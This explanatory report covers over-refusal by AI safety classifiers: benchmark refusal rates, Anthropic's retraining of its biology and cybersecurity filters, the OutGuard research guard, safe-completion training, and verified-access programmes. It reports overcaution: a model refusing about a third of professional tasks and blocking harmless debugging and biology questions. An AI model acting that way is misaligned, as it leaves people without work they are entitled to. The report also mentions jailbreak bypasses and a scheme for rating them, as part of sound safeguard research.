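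Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks from 55 industries. A group at UC Berkeley co-leads it, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. Its evaluators reported in June that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, some of them partway through, and that Opus 4.8 then took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall. These pass rates imply that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15% of the tasks, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and scores on different sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% overall, slightly more than Fable 5 passed either alone or overall, so the filter made little difference to their order.

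Even a few refusals can change which model scores higher when two models perform similarly. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on everyday agent tasks. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Tessl left out 26 tasks, under 3% of the total, that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting those as zero would have lowered Fable 5's average to about 90.3, probably below Opus 4.8's.

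The scores also go out of date when a company changes its filters, even if the model stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 Is Back* compares the June and July releases of Fable 5 on Mercor's own tests. On software tasks that require finding faults from a running system's logs and measurements, the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. It fell only from 61.33% to 59.33% on tasks that require connecting systems, and barely changed on general office work. This fits Anthropic's warning that the cybersecurity classifier it added in July would flag more harmless debugging. The GPQA, Agents' Last Exam and MMLU results all come from the first release, so they don't reflect the July filters or Anthropic's narrowing of the biology filter in August.

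Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the next model still frequently refused tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, so the company again had to use a second model.

### Five percent of sessions, most biology questions

Okonkwo and colleagues contrast their refusal rates with Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions, and conclude that either the classifier reaches well beyond its stated scope or something else causes the refusals. The first explanation is surely part of the answer, since Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology. But the two rates don't conflict, because a medical exam contains only medical questions and Anthropic's figure covers every kind of session.

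Suppose that 4% of sessions are about biology, chemistry or medicine, and that each contains three questions. If the classifiers block 72% of such questions, as in the anonymous test, and each block is independent, 98% of those sessions will contain at least one. If no other sessions are blocked, the overall rate is 3.9%, which is within Anthropic's 5% figure. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write contracts could reasonably rely on that figure, but a biology teacher in June 2026 would have done better to expect a block in nearly every session.

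## Reducing false blocks

A developer can reduce false blocks immediately by raising the threshold or narrowing the safety margin, but the filter then misses more harmful content. To try to avoid this tradeoff, companies and researchers have rewritten the rules a classifier learns from, judged the answer instead of the request, used more computation on doubtful cases and checked who is asking. Researchers have also removed some false refusals with steering vectors and limited unnecessary interventions during decoding, though so far only on open models.

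### Rewriting the rules

The best-documented case is the biology update of August 2026, in which Anthropic changed the classifier that guards Fable 5 but not the model. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They made new training data from the new rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

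In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give clinicians more help. In June, an anonymous tester had found that 72% of exam questions in biology, chemistry and medicine were blocked. If the 85% reduction applied evenly to such questions, about 11% would be blocked, and the chance of at least one block in three questions would fall from 98% to 29%.

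The reduction in blocks was uneven, though. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so a biology teacher may now see very few blocks while a virologist has gained almost nothing. In LatchBio's September tests, Fable 5.1 refused every long biology task, which is consistent with this.

It is also unclear what the 85% refers to. The August announcement applies it to all biology fallbacks, which include correct ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from a few weeks later, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both may be true, but only the second is a measure of false blocks. Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses.

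The cybersecurity classifier, by contrast, had become more likely to flag harmless coding and debugging five weeks earlier. Anthropic had retrained it before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and the new version stopped over 99% of attempts at one reported bypass. Anthropic didn't say how much more harmless work it flagged, but the drop of about 19 points in Mercor's test of finding faults in running systems gives some idea.

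According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. They had tested both the old and new versions, so their opinion isn't evidence that the retraining was needed.

The staff added descriptions of harmless uses in biology, but in cybersecurity they added a behaviour to block that was very close to everyday defensive work. A classifier trained that way will presumably block some of that work too, unless its training data also has many harmless examples from the same area.

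A developer could avoid some of these losses by leaving minor bypasses alone. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would rate 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

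By that standard, the June bypass would have received a rating at or near the bottom, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. The draft lets staff raise a rating but not lower it, so it still favours blocking in doubtful cases.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic improved the classifier and relaxed the policy. Users may now ask the model to find flaws in software, but not to write exploits for those flaws. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code than under the previous safeguards. It also described this in the announcement as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite right, because the old rules were meant to block some of the requests that now pass. The comparison is also with the classifier that had become stricter in July, so part of the gain restores what users lost then.

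Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These figures are consistent if about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Combined with the earlier 60% cut, the new one would leave cybersecurity blocks 84% below the July level, although the earlier figure covers only Claude Code and the new one covers three products. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. They still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

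Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores shows how much the remaining blocks lower Fable's score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a related set of scientific tasks. The tests are different, so the smaller gap may not be an improvement.

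### Judging the answer

Models often respond harmlessly to alarming requests, by refusing or giving a warning. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that filters cause over-refusal when they block based on the request alone. Their guard, OutGuard, uses the model's activations to predict whether its answer is harmful, and works on models that accept images as well as text.

Li and Zhan's main idea is how they label answers. They collected answers to harmless and harmful requests and had five commercial language models vote on whether each answer was safe. An answer counted as unsafe only if it actually helped with a harmful request, so ordinary answers, refusals and warnings all counted as safe.

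OutGuard then trains a small classifier for each layer of the guarded model. Each label covers a whole answer, but only a few tokens may be harmful, so the classifier learns a weight for each token and scores the weighted sum of the activations. Cunningham and colleagues weighted tokens in their probe's training with a similar aim. Li and Zhan keep only the layers whose classifiers do well on validation data, and those classifiers decide by majority vote. For LLaVA 1.6, an open model, they kept 18 layers. The guard added 1.37 GB to the model's 13.16 GB of memory and took about 0.2 seconds per answer.

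The table shows the share of safe cases that OutGuard blocked and the share of harmful answers it missed.

| Test questions | LLaVA 1.6, safe blocked | LLaVA 1.6, harmful missed | Qwen 3.5, safe blocked | Qwen 3.5, harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training data | 7.5% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Other collections | 20.8% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 2.6% |
| Safe XSTest questions | 58.4% | – | 63.2% | – |

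Much of the improvement seems to come from the training data and labels rather than the design. LoD, an older guard that also reads activations, blocked 62.5% of safe cases on LLaVA in its published form. When Li and Zhan retrained it on their own data and labels, the rate fell to 11.2%, not far above OutGuard's 7.5%. But on this model, the retrained LoD also missed 9.5% of harmful answers, up from 0.3%.

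The XSTest result is poor. The other guards did worse, at 71% to 100%, but a filter that stops more than half of these questions has not solved over-refusal. The training data may explain this. Its harmless examples came from a collection of everyday questions about pictures, so OutGuard had probably seen few helpful answers to questions that only sound dangerous. It could have learned that on an alarming subject a refusal is safe and real help is not, which is the very mistake XSTest was written to catch. (XSTest has no pictures, so Li and Zhan generated one for each question, which may have made the test stranger still.)

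Li and Zhan say the verdict arrives before the answer is complete, but their formulas use the activations of every token in the answer. A developer would have to either hold the answer back until it is complete or judge partial answers, which would lead to the same early and late stops as with any streaming classifier.

OpenAI applied a similar idea to training. Its safe-completion method, which Yuan and colleagues described in August 2025 and OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model for the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, instead of training it to either comply or refuse. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. Suppose a user asks for the technical figures behind a small pyrotechnic charge. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. An explanation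 of the general principles that points the user to the relevant standards and a licensed supplier might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it.

On a harmless question, a full answer would score 1 and a refusal 0.2, so the method also discourages over-refusal. OpenAI found that the models became more helpful. It also found that they became safer, especially on dual-use requests, and that their remaining unsafe answers were less severe. However, an engineer who needs exact figures gets a polite general answer and may not notice what is missing. Evaluators may also miss the omission if they count a partial answer as a success. A separate filter can still block a good safe completion if its rules are stricter than the ones the model learned.

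### A slower check on flagged cases

OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a two-tier biology monitor. A fast classifier decides only whether the text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model reads the answer and places it in a written list of biological threats, and the system can block it on that basis. Anthropic's cascades have the same structure, but their second stage gives a score without written reasoning.

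The careful check doesn't have to be extremely accurate if it reads only flagged cases. Suppose a reasoning model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless exchanges. It would block 10,000 in a million if it read all of them, but only 550 if it read just the 5.5% that a first stage sent to it. Its error rate on those cases would be higher, because the first stage selects the ones that look suspicious, but even at 5% it would block 2,750. *Reasoning's Razor* reports that classifiers which reason in writing do badly at very low false-positive rates. Using two stages also avoids this problem, because the first stage has already removed most of the harmless traffic.

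FreoStream is the clearest evidence that a second check reduces over-refusal, since its advantage on GPT-4o's answers disappeared when the researchers removed the reasoning check.

The reasoning model's check takes computation, and the user may have to wait while it runs. Biologists wait most often because nearly everything they ask is about biology, though a pause is much better than a refusal. The first tier also has to be very sensitive, since the reasoning model never checks what the first tier lets through. Even a reasoning model that applies the policy correctly will block a vaccine researcher if the policy forbids detailed virology.

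### When the text can't settle it

Even a perfect classifier would block some harmless requests. A tester hired to attack a hospital's network and a criminal planning to extort the same hospital may send identical requests for an exploit. A classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score. If 1,000 such requests arrive and one comes from a criminal, the system can block them all, which stops 999 legitimate users, or let them all through. More training doesn't help, because the text doesn't show which sender is the criminal.

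Users could explain their purpose to avoid a false block, but a criminal could give a similar explanation. Anthropic says capable attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

Verifying who is asking can reduce false blocks without changing the classifier. Suppose the cost rule sets the threshold at a one in 10,000 chance that a request is criminal. If one in 1,000 requests comes from a criminal, the system should block all 1,000. Now suppose that 600 of the legitimate testers prove who they are, and that only one verified user in 100,000 is a criminal. These testers' requests fall below the threshold and can go through, which reduces the number of legitimate users blocked from 999 to 399 with almost no extra harm.

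Theoretical work has found limits even where the text contains the evidence. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no program can decide in every case whether a model's output breaks a rule about meaning. They also point out that several harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, so a filter that judges each answer separately could prevent this only by blocking harmless pieces. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can tell every harmful prompt from a harmless one. They also describe a setting in which filtering the output is impractically hard.

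These results concern the worst case, with a determined attacker and sometimes a specially constructed model, so they don't predict how often a real filter fails. But they suggest that a developer who keeps widening a filter to stop all harmful text will block more and more harmless text and still let some harmful text through.

### Verified access for professionals

Companies began exempting professionals before Fable 5. In its 2025 report on its new, stricter safeguards, Anthropic said that some users could already use its models without the output classifiers. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

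Anthropic now does this through formal programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
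| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of their work, such as security certifications.

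Some of these conditions mainly make it harder for an outsider to steal a verified user's access, and have little to do with whether the applicant is honest. This matters because the scheme works only while criminals are very rare among verified users. For the same reason, Anthropic requires participants to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse. Some activity, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, is forbidden in every tier.

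Anthropic warns that users approved through verification may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. Security firms also need separate approval to use the programme for clients, and some products they might want to build are not yet eligible.

Biologists have had to wait longer. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Members get safeguards suited to professional biology research, while the other safeguards stay in place.

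OpenAI has a similar programme for cybersecurity called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026 it offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, for tasks such as authorised penetration testing. For the life sciences, OpenAI limited special access to selected institutions with service agreements. It acknowledged that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. A biologist at a small laboratory without such an agreement would have faced that friction and been unable to apply for special access.

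The conditions annoy people who think they shouldn't need permission. In techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objects to waiting days for a decision, handing over his passport and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

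The complaint about data retention is only partly right, because organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal use. The complaint about being blocked is stronger. According to Anthropic's page, nobody needs verification for everyday secure development or for fixing known problems. If the engineer was only fixing his own code, this was an ordinary false block, and the remedy is a better classifier rather than an application form. He also wanted to test whether published attack code would work against his product, and that kind of testing falls under Defense Access.

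Some legitimate defenders won't qualify. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company also considered applicants' legal environments and the risk that someone could force them to share their access. These worries are sensible, but they mean a hospital's security team could be turned down because of the country it is in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the wider effect as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

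Instead of applying, the engineer fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on European servers, and pointed out that criminals can use such models without permission. That is a good argument against blocking work that open models already do well, such as repairing a flaw in one's own code. It is a much weaker argument against blocking the hardest tasks, where Mythos can find flaws that other models miss, so an attacker has no equally good substitute.
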